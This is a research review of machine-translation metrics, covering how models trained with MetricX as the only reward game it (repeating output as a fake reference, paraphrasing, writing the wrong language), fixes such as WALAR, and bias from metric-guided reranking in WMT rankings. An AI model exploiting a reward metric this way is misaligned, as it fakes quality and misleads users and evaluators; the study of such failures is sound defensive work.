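The models trained on MetricX alone produced five kinds of bad output. They repeated their own translation, paraphrased the source without translating it, wrote in the wrong language, added content, or left content out. The paper gives scored examples of the first four.

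| Failure | Requested direction | Candidate | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated translation | English–Chinese | A Chinese translation, the label "Chinese translation:", then the same text again | −2.91 |
| Paraphrase of the source | English–Chinese | An English paraphrase of a sentence about a doorbell company | −0.66 |
| Paraphrase of the source | French–German | A French paraphrase of a sentence about workers and their superiors | −0.37 |
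| Wrong language | English–Spanish | A Portuguese translation of a sentence about tuberculosis | −1.85 |
| Wrong language | French–German | An Italian translation of the sentence about workers | −0.35 |
| Addition | English–Spanish | A Spanish translation with an invented sentence about antibiotics | −3.11 |

The English paraphrase is useless to someone who reads only Chinese, but MetricX-24 deducts less for it than the 1 point normally deducted for a minor error. The paper doesn't give the score of a correct translation of the same sentence, so the examples show that MetricX-24 overrates broken translations but don't show that it ranks them above correct ones.

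The paper gives an xCOMET score of −99.19 for another English paraphrase, of a sentence about USA Gymnastics. This value is certainly wrong, because the paper's xCOMET scores run from 0 to 100. The minus sign may be the only mistake, in which case xCOMET rated the paraphrase almost perfect. The MetricX score for the same text, −3.08, is within the normal range.

Repeating the translation exploits the input format of MetricX-24, in which any reference is joined to the other texts. Liu and colleagues argue that the second copy, which they call a self-generated reference, takes the place of a real one and matches the first copy word for word. In preliminary experiments, the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct produced a self-generated reference in 100% of cases, while the larger Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca never did. GRPO can reinforce only what appears among the eight candidates, so perhaps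 the larger models don't write their translation twice to begin with.

This explanation is plausible, but a direct test would have to show that the doubled text scores higher than a single copy. Juraska and colleagues found that MetricX-24 nearly always scored doubled text lower, but their texts came from much better translation systems and had no label between the copies. A matching "reference" can raise the score of a poor translation more than that of a good one, which may be why the trick worked for such a small model.

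### LLaMAX with MetricX as the only reward

The most detailed results are for LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open language model that translates between about a hundred languages. Liu and colleagues tested it in 1,414 directions, into and out of English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili. The spBLEU metric is a version of BLEU that uses the same tokenizer for every language. The xCOMET scores use a reference translation, and any output in the wrong language counts as 0.

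| Measure | Before training | MetricX only | MetricX and language check | Full repaired reward | Human references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 3.96% | 4.44% | 0% |
| Mean length in tokens | 83.02 | 40.00 | 79.09 | 65.24 | 62.04 |
| spBLEU into the seven languages | 18.81 | 3.27 | 13.71 | 20.87 | – |
| spBLEU out of the seven languages | 15.73 | 1.47 | 12.38 | 18.11 | – |
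| xCOMET into the seven languages | 69.46 | 0.13 | 72.95 | 72.43 | – |
| xCOMET out of the seven languages | 65.73 | 0.01 | 70.84 | 70.25 | – |

The figure of 92.43% suggests that the model may have written English whatever the target language was. The test pairs each of the seven languages with 101 others in both directions, which gives 7 × 101 × 2 = 1,414 directions. Those between two of the seven, such as Turkish–English, count twice. A model that always wrote English would use the right language in the 101 directions into English, six of which count twice, for a total of 107. It would use the wrong language in the other 1,307, which is 92.43% of 1,414.

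Always writing Russian or Swahili would give the same percentage as always writing English, but English fits the xCOMET scores best. The 0.13 in the table appears to be on a scale from 0 to 1, although the other figures are on a scale from 0 to 100. If the model scores 0.9 into English and 0 into the other six languages, its average is 0.9 / 7 = 0.13. Before training, LLaMAX scored 0.89 into English and no more than 0.81 into any of the others. Liu and colleagues don't name the language, so English is an inference.

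Even the translations into English probably got worse. After training, spBLEU averaged 3.27 over seven languages, for a total of 22.9, so the score into English was at most 22.9, compared with 32.24 before training. Rewording could explain part of the drop, but many of these outputs were presumably loose paraphrases like those in the examples.

Omission is harder to establish. The outputs averaged 40 tokens and the references 62, but this may not mean that content is missing, because most of the outputs were in a different language from their references, and languages need different numbers of tokens for the same content. When Liu and colleagues filtered their training sentences by typical length, they kept English sentences of 10 to 50 tokens and Hindi sentences of 50 to 230. So a complete English translation could easily have 40 tokens where the Hindi reference has 80.

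The paper names omission as a failure but doesn't measure it separately. In paired tests, QE metrics now catch most omissions. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), an English–Greek study, reports that CometKiwi preferred the complete translation in 99.33% of 150 omission pairs. This result doesn't make CometKiwi a safe reward, because a training run like that of Liu and colleagues scores about two million candidates, eight for each of 254,000 sentences.

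### A language check and a count of matched words

To repair the reward, Liu and colleagues added two components, a language check and a word-alignment score. They call the resulting method WALAR:

r = −25, if the translation is in the wrong language

r = MetricX score + 20 × F1, otherwise

GlotLID, a program that recognises more than 1,600 languages, performs the language check. F1 measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. An aligner links two words if their vectors from a multilingual model are similar enough in both directions. If the source has m words, the translation has n and the aligner finds L links, precision is L / n and recall is L / m. Their F1 is

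F1 = 2L / (m + n)

The German sentence about the train to Graz has 15 words and its complete English translation 14. Suppose the aligner links 13 of them:

| English candidate | Words | Links | F1 | 20 × F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 14 | 13 | 26/29 = 0.897 | 17.9 |
| *to Graz* missing | 12 | 11 | 22/27 = 0.815 | 16.3 |
| Everything after *today* missing | 8 | 8 | 16/23 = 0.696 | 13.9 |
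| *from platform four* added | 17 | 13 | 26/32 = 0.813 | 16.3 |

A candidate that leaves out *to Graz* loses 1.6 points, so it gets a higher reward than the complete one only if MetricX overrates it by more than 1.6 points. A candidate that leaves out the second half of the sentence loses 4 points. The earlier penalty for length and language (He and colleagues) rejected candidates outside fixed limits, whereas this score falls gradually and can also reflect a short omission. It is less suited to detecting wrong facts. If a candidate has *ten* instead of *nine*, the aligner may still link it to *neun*, because numbers have similar vectors.

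In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues had already studied how word alignment relates to hallucination and omission. They used alignment to sort translations from several tools into preferred and rejected examples for training.

The alignment score encourages translations with source words mixed in, because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself. GlotLID alone often missed such mixtures, so Liu and colleagues also use a program called MaskLID to remove passages in another language before the alignment.

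The language check also depends on the starting model sometimes writing in the right language. If all eight translations are in the wrong language, they all get −25, so none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that sentence. Choosing translation directions in which the model already had some ability probably helped avoid this.

### What each component contributed

With the language check alone, wrong-language output fell to 3.96%, below its level before training. It is harder to tell whether translation quality improved, because xCOMET rose by 3.5 points for translation into the seven languages while spBLEU fell by 5.1. Liu and colleagues blame added content, but the outputs averaged 79 tokens, slightly fewer than the 83 before training, so added content can't be the whole explanation unless the model also left out more.

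spBLEU is more independent of the reward, since xCOMET and MetricX both learned from WMT's human ratings. With word alignment included, spBLEU rose to 20.87 and xCOMET fell by only half a point. The model evidently didn't need to drift so far from the references' wording to satisfy xCOMET.

The weight of 20 for the alignment score was also a choice between the two measures. On a separate validation set, the averages over all directions were:

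| Weight | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 73.58 | −4.38 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 73.99 | −4.82 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 73.44 | −5.17 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 72.85 | −5.15 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 72.53 | −5.27 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 71.09 | −5.35 |

Most of the spBLEU gain came with a weight of 5, which also produced the best xCOMET score. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trust spBLEU more for languages with little data, and because training can inflate the learned metrics. At 25, all three measures got worse. The model may have started to exploit the alignment score itself, for instance with overly literal translations, but they don't investigate this.

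They also fine-tuned LLaMAX without reinforcement learning, using the repaired reward to pick the best of 32 translations for each sentence. This achieved about 70% of WALAR's gain in spBLEU but only 36% of its gain in xCOMET. Reinforcement learning therefore added proportionally more on xCOMET, which resembles the reward, and this suggests that some of the xCOMET gain is inflated.

Human preferences are the best evidence that the full method works. Native speakers compared translations from LLaMAX before and after WALAR training, shown in random order, without knowing which was which.

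| Direction | WALAR better | Equal | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

LLaMAX's average score also rose, from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100, when the judge was Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model that had no part in the reward and was given a reference translation. But neither the people nor Gemini rated the version with only the language check, so these results don't show whether its lower spBLEU meant worse translations. Other researchers could run that comparison with the code, LeiLiLab's *WALAR*, which has separate switches for the language check, the alignment and the masking. It also accepts xCOMET in place of MetricX.

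### Other rewards from 2025 and 2026

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem with COMET metrics in *Translation with Thought*, where they trained language models to reason before translating. When CometKiwi or COMET was the only measure of quality in the reward, its score stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly. They attribute this to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. Some of the paraphrases may be harmless, but copied source words are a defect. After they added BLEU to the reward, both measures rose.

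This remedy needs a human reference for every training sentence, which Liu and colleagues lacked. The remedy was already common in 2025. *RIVAL* (2025) lists MT-R1-Zero, which combines a rule-based score with a learned metric, among recent methods. It also describes a method that takes rewards for individual tokens from xCOMET, so that the model learns which part of a translation is wrong.

Google uses MetricX-24 as a reward in training its released models. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes giving it an empty reference and combining it with other judges, including a model that marks MQM errors, also without a reference, and a language model that judges how natural the text sounds. Combining judges gives some protection, but it helps against wrong-language output only if at least one judge takes the requested language into account. A fluent paraphrase of the source could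 still satisfy a judge of naturalness. When Liu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter TranslateGemma further with WALAR, its average spBLEU rose from 16.01 to 16.97, so Google's mixture had left some room for improvement.

*HOMURA* (2026) trains models to translate under time limits, which favor shorter text and so make omission a particular risk. For one of its rewards, a language model internally translates the candidate back into the source language, then judges whether the core information survived and whether the translation is accurate and fluent. The reward is 1 if the candidate passes both checks and 0 otherwise, so good style can't make up for missing core information, though minor details could still be lost. *SSR-Zero* has the translation model judge its own output, without a reference or a separately trained metric.

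The same kind of collapse can occur in models that write source texts instead of translating them. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) describes models trained to write texts that are hard to translate, using rewards based on learned metrics. One model still produced varied text after 2,000 training steps, but another had collapsed by step 3,500 into a few constructions that earned high rewards. Averaging COMET-based rewards from two translation systems gave the most robust results.

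Simple rules can block the crudest failures. In *PEGRL*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to translate and then revise their own drafts. For Finnish and Turkish, the reward was the sum of CometKiwi and chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words. Any output that repeated itself excessively or exceeded the token limit received −1 instead. The trained 8-billion-parameter model improved on both metrics in both languages.

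Their comparison with a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, shows how much such gains can depend on the metric. On the English–Turkish WMT test set, the trained model matches DeepSeek on CometKiwi (68.14 against 68.13). It is 4.3 points behind on xCOMET, which was not part of the reward, and 8.2 points behind on chrF++, even though chrF++ was half of the reward.

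## System rankings when outputs were selected by a metric

QE reranking and MBR decoding leave the translation model unchanged and use a metric only to choose among finished candidates, so the metric's mistakes can't build up over rounds of training. But if researchers score the chosen translations with the same metric or a closely related one, those mistakes inflate the scores, and a system can move up a ranking without translating any better.

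### Why a chosen candidate scores too high

Suppose a system generates three candidate translations of one source and a quality estimation (QE) metric scores them. The numbers are invented, and "quality" is the score that careful human raters would give.

| Candidate | Quality | Metric's error | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.74 |

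The errors cancel out, so the average score equals the average quality, 0.80. Reranking picks B because it has the highest score, even though A is better. The system then scores 0.85 for a translation whose quality is 0.80.

This case is unlucky, because reranking usually improves quality. As in Gao and colleagues' account of noise, if quality and metric error vary equally, half of the chosen candidate's score lead over the average candidate is real, on average. If both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the real improvement averages 0.018 with three candidates and 0.040 with 20, while the score rises by twice as much. A second metric would show only the real improvement if its errors were unrelated to the first metric's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second metric overstates the improvement by half.

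In MBR decoding, candidate i gets the score

s(i) = average of u(x, hᵢ, hⱼ) over all other candidates j

where x is the source and u is a reference-based metric that treats hⱼ as the reference. In this example, two of the three translations of the sentence about the train to Graz have the right hour:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: *leaves at nine … remains closed* | – | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.895 |
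| B: *departs at nine … stays closed* | 0.88 | – | 0.91 | 0.895 |
| C: *leaves at ten … stays closed* | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | 0.910 |

C wins because it shares *leaves* with A and *stays* with B, and this metric barely penalizes the wrong hour. If it deducted 0.05 for the mismatch, A and B would each average 0.87 and C would average 0.86. Averaging over more candidates doesn't help here, because the metric makes the same mistake in every comparison.

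### Wrong numbers and names under COMET

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used this effect to find flaws in COMET. They trained translation models between English and German, drew 100 random translations of each source, and used MBR decoding to select one. With COMET as the metric, they noticed wrong numbers and names in the selected translations even when most of the 100 had the correct ones. One selected translation gave the year a musician left his band as 1980 instead of 1970, and another misspelled President Tebboune's name as *Tebboene*.

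To measure this, they compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source. F1 is 100 if all of them match. Some mismatches are harmless, such as *15:00* for *3 pm*, so they also counted the real errors in the MBR output by hand.

| Decoding method | F1 for numbers, German–English | F1 for numbers, English–German | Genuine errors, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | – |
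| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 4.4% |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 4.6% |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 DA version | 90.3 | 89.1 | 7.2% |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 MQM version | 82.4 | 77.1 | 16.6% |

Ordinary beam search had the best F1 for numbers, so evaluating its output would rarely expose this weakness in the metric. Random samples contain more errors that the metric can miss.

Amrhein and Sennrich also introduced errors into finished translations and scored them against two human references. The 2020 version's score fell by an average of 0.068 when a number was changed, 0.123 when a name was changed, and 0.360 when an ordinary noun was changed in the same ways. The use of poor-quality candidates as references therefore can't be the whole cause.

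Retraining COMET with about 61,000 damaged examples helped only partly. English–German F1 for numbers rose from 89.1 to 90.2, still lower than with BLEU and chrF++. A suspected cause is that the pretrained encoder gives different numbers very similar vectors, which later training can't easily undo. These COMET models predate COMET-22, so the error rates don't describe current metrics.

### When related metrics share the bias

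In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the problem metric interference, meaning that the same metric, or a related one, both influences a system's output and evaluates it. Several of them work at Unbabel, which develops both COMET and Tower-v2, the translation model in their main experiment. The 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2 generated 20 candidates for each source in the WMT 2023 test sets, and MBR decoding selected one. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and uses no metric.

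The table shows how MBR changed the scores, on scales from 0 to 100 except for MetricX-23, where lower is better.

| Direction and MBR metric | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX-23 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, COMET | +1.31 | +0.99 | +0.71 | −0.22 | −1.25 |
| English–German, BLEURT | +0.30 | +2.39 | +0.50 | −0.27 | −1.75 |
| English–Chinese, COMET | +1.16 | −0.34 | +0.72 | −0.10 | −3.48 |
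| English–Chinese, BLEURT | −0.16 | +1.44 | +0.42 | −0.11 | −4.32 |

COMET and BLEURT scores each rose most when the same metric was used to select the outputs. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a gain of more than one COMET point normally means that people prefer the better-scoring system over 90% of the time. They warn that this rule probably overstates the preference after MBR with COMET. Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 50 raised the COMET gain for English–Chinese from 1.16 to 1.50.

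These averages alone can't distinguish bias from improvement. The other neural metrics mostly rise too, which could mean that the translations are better or that the metrics share the same errors. The fall in chrF may only reflect different wording.

Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at single segments. When they replaced the model with a 70-billion-parameter version, an upgrade that involves no metric, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change in more than 70% of segments. When they instead added MBR with COMET to the smaller model, the two agreed in about 63%, and in roughly a third of segments the new translation scored higher on COMET but not on chrF. COMET scores tended to rise even where chrF stayed the same. MBR with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less. COMET and BLEURT scores have a correlation of 0.75, so BLEURT is a poor independent check on a system that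 used COMET.

Compared with human ratings from WMT 2024, COMET overstated the advantage of a Tower-v2 system that used COMET-based MBR for English–Chinese, but it did not do this for GPT-4. The Tower-v2 system ranked first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

Selecting outputs with a language model judge can also raise that judge's scores while lowering another metric's. For Chinese–English, selecting with Prometheus 2 raised its average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78.

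A metric can also bias rankings earlier, when it is used to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model on 80,000 examples selected from 10 million, either at random or by highest score on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. For English–Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored best on that metric. But for German–English and Chinese–English, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored best on every metric, including xCOMET and MetricX. This bias appears weaker and less consistent than the bias from selecting outputs.

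### Correcting the scores

Their correction, MintAdjust, predicts what COMET would have scored without interference. On translations that no metric selected, a random forest, which averages many small decision trees, learns to predict COMET scores from chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. Its predictions then replace COMET's scores for the MBR output. The input metrics also have some bias, but Pombal and colleagues expect combining them to dilute it.

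The test used the WMT 2024 system with COMET-based MBR. It measured soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently the metric's scores and the human ratings each support the conclusion that one system beats another. It is 1 if the two confidence levels always match.

| Metric | Against all systems | Against the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
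| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction gains almost nothing over uncorrected COMET. Switching to another metric didn't help either, since COMET matched the human ranking at least as well as the alternatives. One variant of MintAdjust reached 0.866 against all systems, but it was the best of 18 variants on the same test data, so its score may be inflated for the same reason as candidate B's.

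### The two rankings of WMT 2025

WMT's 2025 translation competition had so many entries that the organisers used automatic metrics to choose which ones people would rate. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published the automatic results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most language pairs, they averaged the rescaled scores of five evaluators: CometKiwi-XL, xCOMET-XL, MetricX-24, and GPT-4.1 and Command A as judges. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that used quality estimation (QE) reranking or minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, and that human evaluation would replace it. Including GPT-4.1 and Command A was supposed to limit this bias, but some entrants had used the same judging method as a reward.

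*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives the final results and lists each system's methods and its best rank from human raters in any language pair. The table compares some of these ranks with the automatic ones, counting only systems chosen for human rating. A range means that the raters' scores didn't clearly separate the systems.

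| System | Reranking | Translation from English into | Automatic place | Human place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommandA-WMT | MBR | Czech | 3 | 5–6 |
| Yolu | MBR | Estonian | 5 | 7–8 |
| Laniqo | MBR and QE | Estonian | 8 | 12–17 |
| SRPOL | QE | Estonian | 9 | 12–15 |
| Command A | none listed | Egyptian Arabic | 15 | 3 |
| IRB-MT | none listed | Egyptian Arabic | 17 | 7 |
| Command R7B | none listed | Egyptian Arabic | 18 | 11–14 |
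| CUNI-MH-v2 | none listed | Czech | 19 | 16 |

All four systems with reranking placed lower in the human ranking than in the automatic one, and all four without it placed higher. These are the systems' best human rankings, so the drops may be larger elsewhere and the rises smaller. The raters also scored the human reference translations, which could shift a system's rank by one. CUNI-MH-v2 was last in the automatic ranking, so it could hardly fall.

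Command A allows a closer comparison, because CommandA-WMT is a version of the same model with preference tuning, reasoning and MBR decoding. For Egyptian Arabic, they scored as follows:

| Measure | Command A | CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.533 | 0.621 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.238 | 0.311 |
| MetricX-24, sign flipped | −8.5 | −7.0 |
| Command A as judge | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 80.0 | 75.4 |
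| Automatic place | 15 | 5 |
| Human place | 3 | 5–6 at best |

CommandA-WMT never placed higher than 5–6 in any language pair, so human raters put it below the plain model here. All three learned metrics ranked the two in the opposite order, and only GPT-4.1 ranked them as the raters did. The preference tuning may have contributed to this mismatch as much as the MBR decoding did.

The language may also explain part of the difference. GPT-4.1 gave its four highest scores for Egyptian Arabic to Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself, Claude 4 and Command A. CometKiwi-XL scored all four below 0.56, but scored the top seven systems in the automatic ranking above 0.62. The judges' prompt includes the requested language, while CometKiwi's input doesn't. Perhaps the systems that CometKiwi scored highly wrote Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. In that case, some of the disagreement comes from the metrics'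 weakness on wrong-language output and would exist even without reranking.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, is another reason for caution. It came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that it did considerably worse with human raters, and they call the automatic scores biased. Their overview lists preference tuning for this system but neither MBR nor QE. If its developers used a metric to rank the tuning examples, interference could have entered during training. The exception was Bhojpuri, where the organisers used only chrF++ and the system came 21st of 35. It may be weak in Bhojpuri, but tuning to learned metrics could also explain the result.

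Disagreement among the automatic evaluators can also reveal a problem before anyone collects human ratings. Among the 42 Czech systems, Laniqo ranked second on xCOMET-XL but 30th with GPT-4.1 as judge, a gap hidden by its average place of 14th. The organisers' overview doesn't name the metric Laniqo used for selection, so interference is likely but not certain.

Reranking is therefore a plausible cause of several falls in rank in 2025, but the two rankings can't show how many places it accounts for. Measuring its effect would require human ratings of the same model's output with and without reranking.

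### The 2026 edition

WMT again relies on human evaluation for its 2026 ranking. The raters use a contrastive form of ESA for the first time, according to *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes an entry in WMT's evaluation task. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on multilingual translation models, cites the findings under the subtitle *Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale*.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives an unofficial ranking by a language-model judge, without human labels. Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT 5.5 are consistently near the top, and small open models are near the bottom. FACET's developers say this is the expected order, but that is weak support for the ranking because the biased 2025 ranking also separated strong models from weak ones. In Czech, for example, the 2025 ranking put Gemini 2.5 Pro second and Mistral 7B 40th of 42.

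Some entrants now select translations with language models instead of learned metrics. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) have a model compare the candidates in pairs and keep the one that wins the most votes. In their own tests on 2025 data, they report a very clear improvement over scoring each candidate separately.

Evaluation is also moving towards LLM judges. *North Small Translate* used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for the 2026 test set, on the grounds that xCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with human ratings. It cites Lavie and colleagues, whose results were more mixed. An LLM judge avoids interference from systems tuned to COMET or MetricX, but if entrants select their output with similar judges, the bias that Prometheus 2 showed towards its own selections could return.

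### Real improvement and broken output

Reranking can be useful even when it inflates scores. Pombal and colleagues cite four studies from 2022 and 2023 in which people judged translations from metric-guided decoding better than those from ordinary decoding. According to Amrhein and Sennrich, one of these studies found that people preferred MBR with BLEURT to beam search if the translation model was strong enough. In 2025, human raters placed Algharb first for English–Chinese, and Wenyiil shared places 1–3 for English–Ukrainian. Both systems used MBR and QE, but the rankings don't show how either system would have done without these methods.

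Most of the evidence on interference concerns acceptable translations whose scores are slightly too high. The gain of 1.16 COMET points for English–Chinese is only 0.0116 on the scale from 0 to 1, far less than the error in CometKiwi's scores for empty lines. The mistakes that Amrhein and Sennrich found, such as a wrong year, are serious, but the rest of the translation may be sound. Neither they nor Pombal and colleagues counted how often selection returned text that was empty, truncated or in the wrong language.

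QE reranking will select a single broken candidate if the metric overrates it enough. MBR decoding is safer because a broken candidate usually differs from the others and so gets a low average score against them. This protection fails if the metric gives the broken text a high score whatever the reference, as BLEURT did with the German hotel review.

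## Checks that catch what the score misses

Programs far simpler than a learned metric can find many of the broken translations described so far. A word count reveals some translations that stopped early, and a language identification program can find Portuguese where the user wanted Spanish. But each check covers only a few defects and also flags some good translations.

### Five broken outputs

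This constructed example adds a warning to the start of the sentence about the train to Graz. The source is *Achtung, Gleisänderung: Der Zug nach Graz fährt heute um neun Uhr ab, aber der Speisewagen bleibt geschlossen.* The reference translation is *Attention, platform change: Today's train to Graz departs at nine; its restaurant car will stay shut.* The table compares a complete translation with five broken ones.

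The length ratio compares word counts and should be between 0.8 and 1.2. The next column counts how often the most frequent four-word sequence occurs, and three times is suspicious here. Unmatched words are the source words, out of 17, for which a perfect word aligner would find no counterpart. Word overlap is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, a rough substitute for BLEU and chrF.

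| Output | Length ratio | Four-word run | Language | Unmatched words | Word overlap | Looks wrong without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: *Attention, platform change: The train to Graz leaves at nine today, but the dining car remains closed.* | 1.00 | 1 | English | 2 | 56% | no |
| Fluent but unrelated: *The hotel has a heated pool and serves breakfast on the terrace every morning until ten.* | 0.94 | 1 | English | 17 | 0% | no |
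| Stopped halfway: *Attention, platform change: The train to Graz leaves at nine today.* | 0.65 | 1 | English | 7 | 50% | no |
| Looped: *Attention, platform change: The train to Graz leaves at nine today, leaves at nine today, leaves at nine today.* | 1.12 | 3 | English | 7 | 50% | yes |
| Opening skipped: *The train to Graz leaves at nine today, but the dining car remains closed.* | 0.82 | 1 | English | 4 | 38% | no |
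| Source copied: the German sentence | 1.00 | 1 | German | 0 | 6% | yes |

The length ratio, the repetition count and the language check each catch one output. The hotel sentence and the translation without the warning pass all three. Alignment clearly catches the hotel sentence, but the missing warning only raises the number of unmatched words from two to four. The complete translation already has two because *Uhr* and *ab* have no separate English counterparts. The copied source aligns perfectly, which is why the word-alignment reward in *Mending the Holes* also needed a language check.

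Word overlap catches the hotel sentence and the copy, but it can hardly distinguish a complete translation in different words (56%) from one that stopped halfway (50%). BLEU would widen this gap somewhat because it penalises short output. Both BLEU and chrF need a reference, so they can check a test set but not a live system's output.

Another check is to look for identical translations of different sources. It would have exposed the hotel review that BLEURT training produced for a third of the test sentences. It is much less useful for ordinary output, since different sources can have the same correct translation.

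### Signals from the translation model

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) compared such checks on real hallucinations. The researchers trained a German–English model and used it to translate about 1.3 million sentences it hadn't seen in training. Professional translators then annotated 3,415 of the translations, chosen mostly because at least one check rated them among the worst. They found 294 hallucinations, of which 118 were wholly detached from the source, 90 were largely detached and 86 were loops. Despite the selection, 60% of the translations were correct. Guerreiro also led the work on xCOMET, which its developers tested on the same collection.

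The best signal that needed no reference was the translation model's own confidence, or sequence log-probability:

s = (1/L) Σ log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source, yₖ is the k-th token of the translation and L is the number of tokens. A score of −0.74 corresponds to a typical probability of 48% per token and a score of −2.18 to 11%. The model already computes these probabilities when translating, so the check adds almost no computation. But it requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

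Each method with a continuous score flagged roughly the 0.4% of the 1.3 million translations that it scored worst. Sequence log-probability found about as many hallucinations as COMET did with a reference. COMET-QE found fewer than half as many and missed almost all the fully detached ones, but it matched COMET on loops, which is consistent with COMET-QE's greater sensitivity to repetition on DEMETR.

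Flagging a translation when either COMET-QE or sequence log-probability gives it a bad score works better than requiring both, because COMET-QE finds more loops and sequence log-probability finds more detached text. Requiring both would miss nearly 80% of the hallucinations that sequence log-probability finds.

The repetition count flagged 32 of the 86 loops and no other outputs. It flags a translation only if the most frequent four-word run occurs at least two more times in the translation than in the source. It would miss one of the paper's examples, *Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia*, where the run occurs only twice. The check for identical translations of different sources flagged 47 outputs, of which 18 were correct and only 10 were hallucinations.

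These results probably overstate how well the methods work as a group. A hallucination that every method scored as normal had little chance of entering the collection, so nobody knows how many were missed. COMET-QE is also an old metric, though even the largest CometKiwi made mistakes on this collection.

Guerreiro and colleagues also tried to repair 200 translations flagged by sequence log-probability. They had the model generate ten alternatives for each, with parts of its network randomly switched off, and replaced the original with the alternative that COMET-QE scored highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell by about two thirds. So a metric that is poor at finding hallucinations can still help replace them, presumably because most of the alternatives were sound.

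### Omissions in 18 translation directions

In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to omissions and more languages. They used a small version of NLLB-200 to translate between English and eight other languages, and between Spanish and Yoruba. Professional translators marked every missing or invented word in 144 to 197 translations per direction.

The score below is the share of pairs in which a method rates the more seriously damaged translation as worse, averaged over the 18 directions. Guessing would give 0.50. The researchers excluded all translations with hallucinations from the omission scores.

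| Method | What it measures | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | The translation model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| ALTI | How much the output depends on the source | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| ALTI-T | How much the model used each source token | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| COMET-QE | Predicted human rating | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| LaBSE | Similarity of meaning | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| XNLI | Whether each text implies the other | 0.67 | 0.65 |

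The probability a model assigns to its own translation is the best signal for hallucinations but is close to useless for omissions, because a model can assign high probability to every word it writes and still skip a clause. ALTI-T finds more omissions because it estimates how much each source token contributed to the translation. This also makes it weak on hallucinations, since a translation can cover the whole source and then add an invented sentence.

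COMET-QE's 0.59 for omissions comes from a harder test than the 80% to 98% it reached on DEMETR's missing words. DEMETR uses minimal pairs, so the metric compares a damaged translation with its undamaged copy. In HalOmi, the two translations usually have different sources, so differences in difficulty and wording also affect the scores. A live system faces HalOmi's task because it has one translation and no undamaged copy. High accuracy on minimal pairs is therefore weak evidence that any fixed threshold will find omissions.

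COMET-QE reached 0.75 for hallucinations on HalOmi but failed on the German–English collection. The German–English comparison counted only the worst 0.4% of scores, whereas HalOmi compares all the translations. COMET-QE may score hallucinations below most good translations without putting them at the very bottom. The different languages and translation model may also contribute to the gap.

Performance depends heavily on the language. The next table combines hallucinations and omissions. The low-resource languages are Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, each paired with English.

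| Method | High-resource pairs | Low-resource pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLASER-QE | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| LaBSE | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| XNLI | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| COMET-QE | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.69 | 0.67 |

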